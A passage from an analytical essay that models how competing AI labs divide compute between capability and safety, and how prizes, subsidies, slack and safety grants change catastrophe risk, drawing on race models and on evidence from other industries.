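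In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress has the opposite effect and favours restraint over racing, because a firm that waits for safety to catch up loses less time. The labs in the basic model can't wait at all. But in the version where danger grows in proportion to how far a firm is above the threshold, racing remains a possible equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

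*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models firms that build products on a supplier's language model, and finds that subsidies for safety work raise the total amount of it. The model covers everyday failures such as toxic output or bad advice, and has neither a fixed budget nor a catastrophe. The amount of safety work a firm wants is proportional to λ^(−1/(1+β)), where λ is its cost per unit and β here measures how quickly more safety data reduces accidents. If β = 1, halving the cost leads firms to want 41 percent more safety work, while a firm that does nearly all of it alone spends about 29 percent less. So firms spend less on safety when it gets cheaper, even outside a race. There they keep the savings as profit, while in a race under a fixed budget the savings go to capability.

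In Tsoy's model, the effect of a subsidy also depends on who gets it. Subsidizing the product firms can lead the supplier to do less safety work, although total safety work still rises. If the supplier already does so much that the firms do none, only a subsidy to the supplier helps.

### Attaching conditions to a discount

In their own summary of the 2023 paper *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen doesn't consider price changes alone an especially promising way to improve safety, and suggests that discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

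The basic model gives the same result, at least at θ = 1. Offering both labs half-price compute for all purposes would not change safety there, because it only makes them richer. Suppose instead that each lab has M = 5 and gets the discount only if it buys at least 8 units of safety. Both labs then choose s = 8 and x = 2, and the safe probability is 80 percent instead of 67. If one lab refused the offer while its rival accepted, its expected prize would fall from 0.40V to about 0.30V, so both accept the safety condition to stay competitive.

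Any discount that applies only to safety work gives labs a reason to relabel their training runs. If they passed off all their capability compute as safety compute, they would get both at half price. At θ = 0, the safe probability would still be 76 percent, because it doesn't depend on the price of capability, but each lab would have twice as much capability as under an honest subsidy. At θ = 1, the subsidy's whole benefit would disappear. At θ = 2, the safe probability would be 77 percent, slightly lower than with no subsidy.

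## Allowing for slack

In the basic model, every unit a lab spends on safety lowers its chance of winning. Slack is whatever a lab can move to safety with little or no effect on that chance. A lab may have slack because it is well ahead of its rivals. It may also have slack because it spends resources on something besides safety and capability, such as serving customers, that it can cut without slowing its capability work. Any lab can have this second kind of slack, not just the leader.

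### Unequal budgets

Suppose lab 1 has a budget of 6 and lab 2 has 1.76, with θ = 0, d = 0 and the proportional contest. Lab 1's equilibrium condition is

x₂/(x₁(x₁ + x₂)) = 1/(s₁(1 + s₁))

and lab 2's is the same with the subscripts swapped. The left side equals the rival's chance of winning divided by the lab's own capability spending. A lab that already wins most of the time has less to gain from more capability, so it stops buying capability sooner.

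The solution is s = 3 and x = 3 for lab 1, and s = 0.76 and x = 1 for lab 2. If its rival also had a budget of 6, lab 1 would choose s = 2.3. The lead therefore raises the probability of lab 1's system being safe to 75 percent, from 69 percent. It also lowers the share of lab 2's budget that goes into safety to 43 percent, from the 51 percent lab 2 would choose against an equal rival.

Lab 1 wins three-quarters of the time, and the probability of a safe outcome is 0.67. Splitting the same total of 7.76 units equally would lower it to 0.62, so concentrating a fixed total in one lab makes the race safer. If both labs had 6 units, the probability would be 0.69, slightly higher than when one of them has only 1.76, because the poorer lab still wins a quarter of the time and its system is safe only 43 percent of the time.

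The leader in this example doesn't have much slack. If it moved another tenth of a unit to safety, its 75 percent chance of winning would fall by about 0.64 percentage points. In an even race where each lab has 6 units, the same move would lower a lab's 50 percent chance by 0.68 points, only slightly more. The leader puts more into safety because its loss is smaller relative to its chance of winning.

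A head start of h units of capability works like a budget larger by h, except that the lab can't turn that capability back into safety. A lab with a budget of 3 and a head start of 3 would also choose s = 3 against the rival with 1.76, spending its whole budget on safety and relying on the head start to win.

### When a lead fails to buy safety

The value of a lead depends heavily on the contest function and on who can cause a disaster. The table divides 10 units between two labs. The last column assumes the bigger spender always wins, and the other results use the proportional rule. In the third and last columns, only the winner can cause a disaster.

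| Budgets | Leader's safety spending | Safe probability, only the winner can cause a disaster | Safe probability, either lab can | Safe probability, bigger spender always wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 2.0 | 67% | 44% | 0% |
| 6 and 4 | 2.5 | 67% | 44% | 67% |
| 7 and 3 | 3.1 | 69% | 41% | 80% |
| 9 and 1 | 5.1 | 77% | 26% | 89% |

When the bigger spender always wins, the leader only has to match its rival's entire budget and can spend the rest on safety. With budgets of 7 and 3, that leaves 4 units, the size of the lead. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues has a similar result. If the leading team knows that it is ahead by Δ, it can raise its safety level to Δ/e before the second team finds it worthwhile to overtake, where e is the enmity between the teams.

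*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* models a frontrunner with a relative capability advantage and uses a parameter σ for technological uncertainty, or luck. As σ approaches zero, the smallest advantage guarantees a win, but the advantage has less effect on who wins as σ grows. A lead provides the most slack when luck matters little. When the outcome is almost entirely luck, even a lab with no lead can add safety without much reducing its chance of winning.

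If either lab can cause a disaster, a large lead makes the race more dangerous, because the poorer lab's budget is too small to make its system safe. Fear of disaster doesn't solve this at θ = 0. With d = 2V and budgets of 9 and 1, the poorer lab spends 97 percent of its budget on safety, but the probability of a safe outcome is only 44 percent, compared with 60 percent when each lab has 5. Even if the poorer lab spent its whole budget on safety, its system would have only an even chance of being safe. This is probably too pessimistic, since a lab that spends almost nothing on capability would have a weak system, which would be much easier to make safe if the safety burden θ were positive.

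People in experiments also behave somewhat like the poorer lab. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they had fallen behind or after a competitor had chosen it. Their measured attitudes to risk didn't significantly predict these choices once the experimenters accounted for race position and the history of play. The game was idealised, so the result is better evidence of the direction of the pressure than of its size in a company.

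A leader may also be unsure that it has a lead. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's internal progress becomes visible to its rival only after a deployment lag. A longer lag lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond, so the firm has more reason to break an agreement to go slowly. A firm that suspects its rival of building a hidden lead in this way can't safely treat its own apparent lead as slack.

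### Customers as a third use of compute

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* gives the fullest treatment of slack from a third use. Here x, s and i are the shares of compute for capability research, safety research and customers, and Gan calls the starting split of 50, 5 and 45 percent "full speed". The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An index F measures capability and rises from 0 to 1 over the period. It grows at the rate

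dF/dt = φ(F)·√(xK)

Here K is the lab's total compute, which doubles every six months, and φ(F) measures how much AI helps AI research, which grows tenfold over the period. Because of the square root, halving the research share slows progress by about 29 percent at a given date and capability. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, and a lab that halved its research share would finish 4.1 months later. Without growth in compute, the delay would be 7.5 months.

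Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which protects against later dangers:

dS/dt = 0.086·(½ + ½·√(s/0.05)) per month

Half of the learning at full speed needs no dedicated compute and might come, for example, from studying models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns to compute, so doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

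The monthly hazard, meaning the rate at which catastrophe strikes if it hasn't already happened, is

(h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt)·e^(−S)

The first term, state risk, is the danger of having a model of capability F in use, so it builds up with time. The second, step risk, comes from training a more capable model and depends on how far the lab advances, regardless of speed. Knowledge, S, reduces both, and each additional 0.69 units halves the hazard. At full speed, a lab gains that much in about eight months. H is the total hazard over the period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan sets this probability at 75 percent for full speed.

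A regulator then chooses the shares to minimise this probability under two limits. Customers can lose at most a set amount of service, usually 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the takeoff period. The lab can be at most 12 months late in reaching any capability level, because a rival might otherwise overtake it.

### Who should give up the compute

A lab can take extra compute for safety from customers or from capability research. If it takes the compute from customers, safety improves and the lab still reaches every capability level on the original date. In terms of the race, this compute is slack, although customers lose service.

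Taking compute from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of danger, but it also exposes the lab to state risk for longer. On balance, in Gan's comparison at shares of 50, 14.8 and 35.2 percent, it lowers the hazard by 25 percent more than taking the same amount from customers.

Slower research also harms customers, because they wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will release when it finishes. If all those chips can serve customers at once, taking a percentage point of compute from research harms customers 68 percent more than taking it from them directly. The extra 25 percent of safety doesn't justify that harm, so the compute should come from customers. If customers can't use any of the released chips, taking the point from research harms them 6 percent less, and some of the compute should come from research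 too.

The two sources are equally good when customers receive 63.5 percent of compute after the takeoff period. Customers are the better source if their share is higher, and research is if it is lower. In the baseline, customers would get 95 percent if they could use every released chip and 45 percent if they could use none, so the better source depends on how many they can use.

The threshold is also sensitive to several assumptions:

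| Change from the baseline | Threshold |
|---|---|
| No change | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65 percent of compute | 97.4% |
| Capability research starts with 35 percent of compute | 46.6% |
| Research speed is proportional to compute | 41.1% |
| Nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116.0% |
| Extra service loses value faster (fourth root instead of square root) | 239.9% |
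| Extra service loses value more slowly (exponent of three-quarters) | 42.9% |
| Customers may lose 34.5 percent of service instead of 11.5 | 106.5% |

A threshold above 100 percent means that taking compute from research loses less value than taking it from customers, no matter how much compute customers can use. A large research share has this effect because removing one percentage point of it causes little delay. The same is true when most safety learning needs no compute, because extra chips then add little knowledge, while delay still gives all the learning more time. It is also true when customers have already lost a lot of service, or lose value quickly as service shrinks, because taking more compute from them then loses a lot of value.

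The length of the takeoff period matters much less. The threshold is 60.6 percent for a 9-month period and 60.9 percent for a 36-month period. If danger continues after the period, the threshold rises to 66.2 percent at most.

The baseline answer looks fragile given the evidence Gan cites. Once research's share of compute exceeds 64 percent, taking compute from research sacrifices less than taking it from customers in every case, and the disclosed accounts discussed earlier put at least 73 percent of one lab's compute spending outside paying customers. Short-run estimates of demand for language models also suggest that extra service loses value even faster than the fourth root implies. Both point towards slowing capability research. That lab's customers may already be getting less compute than they would buy, in which case their share contains little slack.

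### How much safety the slack buys

If customers pay at a constant rate, the 11.5 percent limit lets the safety share rise from 5 to 14.8 percent. Learning speeds up by about 36 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent with no delay in capability.

Spending the safety compute early works better. If the shares can change once during the period, the best plan gives safety 25.8 percent of compute until capability reaches 0.3 and 5 percent after that, which lowers the probability to 52 percent. With twelve stages, the best plan starts with more than a third of compute in safety and returns to 5 percent halfway through the capability range, which lowers the probability to 51 percent. Safety knowledge gained early protects against nearly all the danger still to come. Customers also lose less service, because each percentage point of compute provides less of it at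 the start, when the lab has less compute and weaker models.

At this limit on lost service, cutting capability research as well would lower the probability by at most another 0.9 points. Cutting research matters more if customers can give up a great deal of service. With a limit of 69.1 percent, the best twelve-stage plan gives a probability of 30 percent if only customer service is cut and 21 percent if research is cut too, even when customers can use all the released chips.

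These percentages follow from a scenario, and Gan doesn't present them as estimates of the real danger. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. The proposal gives the numbers "for the sake of example" and stresses that takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment are very uncertain. It also suggests that assessors might put the risk at around 40 percent under a regime that requires companies to show that their work is safe. Gan treats this figure as the risk left by a 12-month pause at the start and uses it to calculate how productive safety research is. If the pause lowered the risk to 30 or 50 percent instead, the best twelve-stage plan would leave a risk of 43 or 58 percent, respectively, rather than 51.

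The same plan lowers a 25 percent chance of catastrophe to 14 percent. But slack reduces the risk little if the lab can't use it to improve safety. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as Gan assumes and the underlying dangers stay the same, the chance of catastrophe is about 98 percent at full speed and still about 97 percent with a constant safety share of 14.5 percent.

Gan also models a single lab under a regulator's control. The lab has no aims of its own, and its rival appears only as the 12-month deadline. The model therefore leaves out the lab's own incentive to compete, which is the main reason a racing lab might not spend its slack on safety. Suppose each lab in the baseline race takes one unit of compute from a third use, serving customers, so that its budget for safety and capability rises from 5 to 6. If both labs put the whole unit into safety, they lose no capability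 and the safe probability rises from 67 to 75 percent. If they choose for themselves, competition leads them to put only 0.27 units into safety and the rest into capability, and the safe probability rises to only 69 percent.

### Spending a lead as time

Under the allocation rules, the lab uses little of its 12-month lead. The longest delay is 5.5 months, even when customers can use none of the released chips and may lose 69.1 percent of their service. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the same takeoff model to examine what a lab could do by using more of its lead.

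The lab first puts all its compute into safety research and then repeats the full-speed path of capability research. Because compute quadruples in a year, a lab that starts a year late can follow that path with one-eighth of its compute instead of one-half, which frees another three-eighths for safety or customers. A model with one fixed budget has no such slack, because waiting doesn't reduce the share of the budget that capability research needs.

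If the lab puts all the freed compute into safety, and safety research is just productive enough to keep the monthly hazard close to 1 percent, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Customers lose all the value of two years' service, or 13 percent of the value over five years. At the productivity Gan calculated from the 40 percent figure, the plan of this kind that loses the least value needs only 7.5 months of safety research first and loses 4.1 percent of the five-year value.

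The year comes from the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped. A leader that used the whole year would have no lead afterwards. The calculation also doesn't account for the rival speeding up when it sees the leader pause, or getting results faster than expected. A lab can count on less of this time in a closer race.

### Do firms with more slack buy more safety?

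In Gan's model, a regulator orders firms to put their slack into safety. Studies of other industries give some evidence on whether firms do so voluntarily. Most of these studies measure injuries or accidents, because few firms track their safety spending.

The study closest to this question is of metal mines in the United States. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, first published in 2022, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) point out that a higher metal price gives a mine more cash for safety equipment but also makes an hour of training more expensive, because the miners could have spent it producing metal. They compared quarterly prices of 16 metals over three decades with each mine's injuries and safety inspections.

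A 1 percent rise in the price of a mine's own metal led to 0.15 percent more injuries and illnesses per full-time worker and 0.13 percent more safety violations. The opportunity cost of safety therefore outweighed the effect of the extra cash. But many mines belong to companies that also own mines producing other metals. When the price of those other metals rose, the parent company had more cash while the value of the mine's own output stayed the same, and the mine's injury rate fell.

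This supports the idea that slack increases safety, provided that it doesn't come with a stronger reason to produce. In an AI boom, the two usually come together. The basic model gives a similar result when a disaster makes labs lose something besides the prize. With R = 5 and d at twice the prize, the safe probability is 75 percent. If the prize doubles and d stays the same, it falls to 72 percent.

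In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) tracked injuries at the workplaces of American firms in many industries from 2002 to 2009. When a firm's debt relative to its assets rose by one standard deviation, the injury rate at its workplaces was 5.6 percent higher the next year. They also studied three events that changed cash flow at some firms but not others: a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad, the start of the financial crisis, and large swings in oil prices. Together, the results from these events imply that one standard deviation of extra cash flow lowers the injury rate by about 8 to 12 percent.

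Firms did not receive the extra cash at random, so those that gained it may have differed in other ways. Cohn and Wardlaw argue that one hidden difference is unlikely to explain the results of three unrelated events. But the simple link between injuries and cash disappeared when they compared each workplace only with itself. They also cite an earlier, smaller study in which firms with more debt had fewer safety violations.

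Financial pressure can also come from lenders. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplace safety gets worse when a firm breaks the terms of a loan and its creditors push it to cut costs.

The evidence from airlines is more mixed. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 American carriers between 1957 and 1986. An operating margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents the following year. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The main estimate is rather imprecise, though the effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with its own average. The effect was strongest for small carriers, and there was no clear effect for large ones. Rose suggests that large airlines may have had easier access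 to finance or faced closer inspection.

Madsen's later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, described in BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, found that airlines were safest when their profits were either well above or well below their recent level. Each 10 percent deviation from the profit target went with a 7 percent lower likelihood of an accident. One possible explanation is that managers are most tempted to save on safety when a small saving would let them reach the target. If so, a lab slightly behind its rival might be less careful than one far ahead or far behind. In the basic model, by contrast, falling further behind always makes a lab less careful.

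The effects in these studies are modest. Reductions of 7 to 12 percent would lower a 20 percent chance of disaster to about 18 percent. They also come from ordinary changes in cash flow and profit, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if a lab had ten times the slack.

Injuries and air accidents happen often enough for managers to learn from them, and firms pay for many of them through insurance, lost working time and lower demand. A catastrophe from advanced AI may come without earlier accidents to learn from, and the lab would bear only a small part of the harm. AI labs are therefore probably less likely than mines or airlines to turn spare resources into safety. In their access to money, at least, the leading labs resemble Rose's large carriers more than the small ones. The result from the mines' own metal prices may therefore be a better guide to their behavior than the studies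 of firms short of cash, because the value of other uses for their chips is more likely to limit their safety spending than a lack of money.

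## Comparing with models in which safety has its own resources

A lab with a fixed budget must give up some capability to increase safety. Other labs may fund safety with money they could have kept, or draw on resources that have no other use, and some safety progress may come from outside the labs. We can see which earlier results depend on the fixed budget by changing only that assumption. The rest of the basic model stays the same: two labs, the proportional contest, a disaster that only the winner can cause and, unless stated otherwise, a safety burden θ of zero.

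### When labs can buy as much as they want

Suppose that a unit of capability and a unit of safety each cost 1/18, and that a lab keeps whatever it doesn't spend. With V = 1 and d = 0, lab 1's payoff is

(x₁/(x₁ + x₂))·(s₁/(1 + s₁)) − (x₁ + s₁)/18

For two identical labs, the last unit of capability and the last unit of safety are each worth their price when

s/(4x(1 + s)) = 1/18 and 1/(2(1 + s)²) = 1/18

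The second condition gives s = 2, and the first then gives x = 3. The labs made the same choices with a fixed budget of 5.

They match because, if one lab with 5 units received slightly more budget and the other did not, its expected prize would rise at a rate of 1/18 per unit. At a price of 1/18, it therefore has no reason to buy more or less than 5. Economists call this value a shadow price. If both labs received more, each would gain at a rate of only about 0.016 per unit, because their extra capability would cancel out. An outsider who saw only the split of 3 and 2 therefore couldn't tell a fixed budget from open spending until something changed.

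Whether a third lab would join the race depends on whether spending is open or budgets are fixed. With open spending, each of two labs expects to win 1/3 and spends 5/18, so it gains 1/18 by racing. A third lab that entered against these two would lose money however much it spent. If all three raced anyway, each would buy about 2.4 units of capability and 1.4 of safety, and would lose about 0.015. With fixed budgets, the third lab would join because its budget has no other use. Results about adding labs therefore need a check that the extra labs would want to race. Jensen and colleagues defer that check to later work because players in their model can't enter or leave.

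Extra cash also has a different effect on a lab that can choose its total spending. Such a lab already buys everything worth its price, so a gift of cash wouldn't change its spending. Anthropic's sale of shares for $56 billion or more would affect its safety spending only if a shortage of cash had been limiting it, or if the sale made later funding cheaper. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm can raise or lower the risk, depending on the number of firms, but their result is about firms that can't choose their total spending.

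### The effect of a larger prize

With d = 0, doubling the prize changes nothing under a fixed budget, as in the first example with chips. If a disaster means each lab loses another 0.2 on top of the prize, then with R = 5 and V = 1 the equilibrium condition gives s = 2.16. Doubling the prize lowers s to 2.08 and the safe probability from 68.3 to 67.6 percent. The additional loss is now a tenth of the prize instead of a fifth, so labs give it less weight and move a little budget to capability.

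To compare this with open spending, we set the price at about 0.060, where labs would choose the first of these splits for themselves. At that price, a larger prize now makes the race safer, since doubling it raises s from 2.16 to 3.28 and the safe probability from 68 to 77 percent.

When the prize grows, the labs still give the disaster cost less weight, and their safety share falls from 43 to 34 percent. But a larger prize is also worth more effort, so each lab's total spending rises from 5 to about 9.6 units. If the total had risen that far with no change in the prize, s would have reached 3.40. The shift towards capability lowers it by only 0.12, to 3.28.

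Both labs want to take part, both before and after the prize doubles. Before it doubles, each has an expected payoff of −0.022, but withdrawing would be worse. If one lab withdrew and the other kept its plans, the lab that left would save its money but still face a 32 percent chance of disaster, for an expected payoff of −0.063. If the remaining lab instead became as careful as it wanted to be without a rival, the lab that left would still expect −0.045. Both therefore stay and expect to lose, because a firm outside the race also suffers from a catastrophe, as Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris' account. After the prize doubles, each lab expects to gain about 0.14.

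The fixed-budget result that richer prizes lead labs to cut safety is fragile. If doubling the prize led each lab to find 5.2 percent more resources, from 5 units to 5.26, safety spending would stay at 2.16. Any larger increase in resources would make the race safer. The result therefore depends on total resources hardly changing with the prize.

Leaving total spending open doesn't improve safety when capability makes safety much harder to achieve. At θ = 1, the ratio s/x is 2(1 + d/V) whether the total is fixed or open, and doubling the prize lowers the safe probability from 71 to 69 percent in both cases. The extra spending under an open total doesn't change this result because it raises capability as fast as safety. With θ above 1, the extra spending would itself lower the safe probability.

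Gan's three racing labs fit neither arrangement exactly, because when they want more strongly to win, they take chips from their customers and not from the safety team. Gan also separates the contest for the prize from the labs' other reasons to hurry. A racing lab demands an 8.3-point fall in cumulative hazard before it accepts another month of delay. Impatience and the fact that each lab bears only part of the danger account for 0.75 of those points, and the contest accounts for the rest.

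If speed no longer affected who won the prize, more than 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule would disappear. The share is this large only when this contest for the prize is removed before the other cause. Averaged over both orders, it is 65 percent, or 44 percent in a scenario where racing at full speed carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. So the size of the prize may matter less than how much a lab can improve its chance of winning by going faster.

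### Grants that pay only for safety

Suppose each lab has 3 units it can use only for capability and 2 it can use only for safety. When θ = 0, one more unit for safety raises s from 2 to 3 and the safe probability from 67 to 75 percent. A larger prize has no effect, because the lab can't move resources between safety and capability. More resources for capability don't change the safe probability when θ = 0, but they lower it when θ is positive. At θ = 1, two labs with 3.33 units of safety and 1.67 of capability have a safe probability of 67 percent. Giving each lab an extra unit would lower this to 56 percent if the unit could be used only for capability, but would leave it at 67 if the labs could divide the unit themselves.

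Most labs that receive a safety grant also spend their own money on safety, and they can cut that spending in response, which is called displacement. If each lab with R = 5 receives one unit for safety, it reduces its own safety spending from 2 to about 1.27 and puts the difference into capability. Total safety rises by only 0.27, and the safe probability reaches 69 percent instead of the 75 percent it would reach without displacement. The labs would have made the same choices if the grant had no conditions.

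The earmark binds once the grant is larger than the total a lab would have chosen to spend on safety, which in this example is about 2.7 units. Each lab then spends its whole budget of 5 on capability and has no safety spending of its own left to cut, so any further grant adds to safety in full. The first 2.7 units, however, raise safety by only 0.7. The earmark on a smaller grant can also bind if the lab has promised not to reduce its own safety spending, or if the grant pays for work that can't replace anything the lab does.

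With open spending, a small safety grant fully displaces the lab's own safety spending. At a price of 1/18, each lab wants 2 units of safety whoever pays for them, so a lab granted one unit buys one fewer and keeps the money. A grant above 2 units increases safety, but it also encourages some extra capability spending, because the winner is more likely to collect the prize, which makes winning worth more effort. A grant of 3 units raises capability spending, x, from 3 to about 3.4. Tsoy's model of firms that build on a supplier's language model also has open spending. In it, a firm's effective safety data is k + (n + 1)^ρ, where k is the firm's own data and n is the supplier's, so the supplier's work can replace work that the firm would have paid for.

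### Evidence on displacement

Nobody seems to have directly measured how safety grants affect AI labs' own spending, so the best evidence comes from other grants with a restricted purpose. American economists have studied one such grant, Title I, for decades. It gives school districts federal money for disadvantaged pupils, and the law requires districts to add this money to their own spending rather than use it to replace that spending.

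*Federal Aid and Equality of Educational Opportunity* finds that when the programme began in the South, a dollar of aid raised school spending by 46 cents in the average district and by nearly a dollar in districts that had little scope to cut their own contribution. This matches the model's prediction that a grant has its full effect when the recipient has little spending of its own to cut.

Displacement can take time. *Do federal grants boost school spending?* (2003) uses the sudden changes in Title I grants that followed each new census. State and local revenue didn't respond at first, but within three years local governments had offset much of the change. An evaluation of a safety grant after one year might find no displacement only because the lab hadn't yet made its next budget.

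Later rules seem to have protected part of the money. Lee (2026), in *Supplanting or Supplementing?*, compared districts just above and below a poverty threshold for extra Title I aid between 2008 and 2017. By then, many states required districts to keep up their own contributions to running costs, and Lee found no systematic displacement in that spending. But districts at the threshold spent 6 to 7 percent less than average on buildings and equipment, which those rules mostly didn't cover. The rules may not be the only reason running costs were protected, because grants had also become harder to predict once officials updated the poverty figures every year. A lab would be doing the equivalent if it kept its safety compute at the promised level but moved its best safety researchers to other work.

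The route the money takes also matters. Federspiel and Borghi (2026), in *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing*, studied 105 low- and middle-income countries from 2005 to 2019. Health aid that passed through a recipient's public sector was associated with a modest fall in the government's own health spending. Several earlier studies they review found that aid displaced government spending only through that channel, perhaps because a government can anticipate such aid and adjust its budget. This suggests giving safety money to outside institutes instead of labs. The advantage would be smaller if an institute published tests that labs could use in place of their own, since labs could then spend less on testing.

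Research on subsidies for company R&D looks more encouraging. *The impact of R&D policies* (Fornaro, 2026) reviews about 20 years of studies and concludes that public support generally increases private research spending. An earlier survey that Fornaro summarises found an increase in about 60 percent of studies. But the average response is small. *The relative effectiveness of R&D tax credits and R&D subsidies* pools many estimates and finds that a dollar of public support leads firms to add about 7.5 cents of their own.

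These results are evidence against complete displacement, in which a grant would leave a firm's total research unchanged, but not against displacement within a fixed budget. In the example with R = 5, the lab's total research also rises by the full unit of the grant, but 0.73 of that goes to capability. Measuring only total R&D would therefore make this grant look like a success. Fornaro also describes Finnish evidence that subsidies do more for firms that have trouble raising money, which is a reason to expect less from grants to the richest AI labs.

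A safety grant is probably most useful when it pays for work that no lab would otherwise do. Fornaro cites a study of public research centres that Brazil set up from the 1970s to work on its own soils and crops, which found that the centres added to research on those subjects without displacing research elsewhere. A grant for tests that customers already demand would probably displace much of a lab's own spending on them, because the lab has a commercial reason to run them anyway.

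### Safety that advances outside the race

In some models, labs don't choose how much to spend on safety. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, treats safety as a threshold that rises at a fixed speed g. Each of two firms chooses its development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Development costs nothing, and a firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. Since g is less than 1, a firm that keeps racing eventually passes the threshold.

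While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster can end both firms' profits. The hazard rate is either constant or rises with that firm's distance above the threshold. Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability A and a rival with capability B earns profits at the rate e^(αA − βB). Because α is larger than β, equal progress by both firms raises both firms' profits.

Fudenberg and Koh compare a racing pattern, in which both firms always go at full speed, with a pacing pattern. In the pacing pattern, firms that are level at the threshold advance together at speed g. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, while the leader chooses how far above safety to stop and waits there. If safety is too far behind, waiting is not worthwhile and the leader keeps racing.

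Suppose the hazard is a constant h everywhere above the threshold. There are then three possibilities:

| Hazard | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| h below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing from a level start at the threshold |
| h between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Either racing or pacing |
| h above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing |

If the hazard rises with distance, the same conditions hold with h replaced by an "effective hazard". This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the rising hazard.

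The lower limit comes from comparing both firms racing with both firms pacing. Racing makes both firms' profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When that is more than the hazard, both prefer to race, and neither would benefit from a promise to slow down. The upper limit applies to a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. The rival's progress hurts the leader either way, but by slowing to the speed of safety the leader also gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α, so it slows down only if the hazard is greater than this amount.

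Between the limits, both firms would be better off pacing, but each races if it expects the other to. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader starts at the threshold with a small lead. If it lets its rival catch up and the two then race, it earns 1.5 percent less than by racing at once, and that small loss is enough to keep it from slowing down alone. If the firms expect any departure from pacing to start a permanent race, they can sustain pacing whenever they prefer it to racing, provided they notice departures soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the firms could help with this.

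Faster safety progress can move the firms from one case to another. With α = 2, β = 1 and h = 0.3, only racing is possible at g = 0.5, because h is below the lower limit of 0.5. At g = 0.8 the limits are 0.2 and 0.4, so either pattern is possible. At g = 0.9 the limits are 0.1 and 0.2, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. Safety then advances almost as fast as the firms can, so they give up little by staying level with it.

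Faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, because racing firms move above the threshold more slowly. As a result, faster safety progress may never rule out racing if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to distance above the threshold. With the same α and β and a discount rate of 3, racing remains an equilibrium at every safety speed below 1 if the hazard rises by no more than 4 per unit of distance. The firms would be racing only slightly above the threshold, where the hazard is low.

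The results differ from those under a fixed budget, where labs divert part of the savings from cheaper safety, mostly because the firms have different choices. Fudenberg and Koh's firms don't pay for safety, so they can't cut it, and they can wait for it to catch up. In the safety-performance model that Modeling Cooperation describes, developers choose a level of performance once and can't wait, so competition can cancel a breakthrough's whole benefit. An outside safety programme may therefore do more good if labs can watch each other and slow down later than if they have already committed to a split of their budget.

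A fixed g is hard to defend for all of AI safety, because the leading labs do much of the research themselves. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another race model in which players don't control the rate of safety learning, lists the fixed rate as a limitation. It proposes letting each player raise the rate by investing in safety research, with diminishing returns. Players who invested different amounts would then face different risks of building a misaligned system. Gan's assumption that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute is a compromise between assuming outside progress and assuming a shared budget.

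### Which arrangement fits which developer

The first three rows of the table use the basic model with θ = 0. The prize column has d = 0.2 and the other two have d = 0.

| Arrangement | The prize doubles | Each lab gets one more unit of unrestricted money | Each lab gets one more unit for safety only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | Safety spending falls from 2.16 to 2.08 | Safety spending rises by 0.27 | Safety spending rises by 0.27 |
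| Open spending | Safety spending rises from 2.16 to 3.28 | No change, and the lab keeps the money | No change, and the lab keeps what it saves |
| Separate safety pool | No change | Safety spending rises by 0.27, or not at all if the money can go only to capability | Safety spending rises by 1 |
| Outside progress (Fudenberg and Koh) | No change if all profits double; more racing if profits grow faster with capability | More racing if the money raises the firms' top speed | More pacing if the money speeds up safety |

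The entries for Fudenberg and Koh's model show only directions because the model has no budgets. With g = 0.8 and h = 0.3, raising the firms' top speed from 1 to 1.2 would raise the limits to 0.4 and 0.8, so only racing would remain. A safety programme that raised g to 0.9 would have the opposite effect.

The right row for a given developer, resource and period depends on what the developer would give up to run an extra safety experiment. The fixed budget fits if the developer would have to take chips from a training run because it couldn't get more in time. Open spending fits better if it would rent more chips and end the period with less cash. A separate pool fits if the experiment would use money or staff that couldn't be used for anything else, and the developer wouldn't cut its own safety work in return. Outside progress fits if the developer's spending wouldn't noticeably change how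 fast safety improves. If the chips would come from serving customers, the developer has slack, and none of the four rows quite fits.

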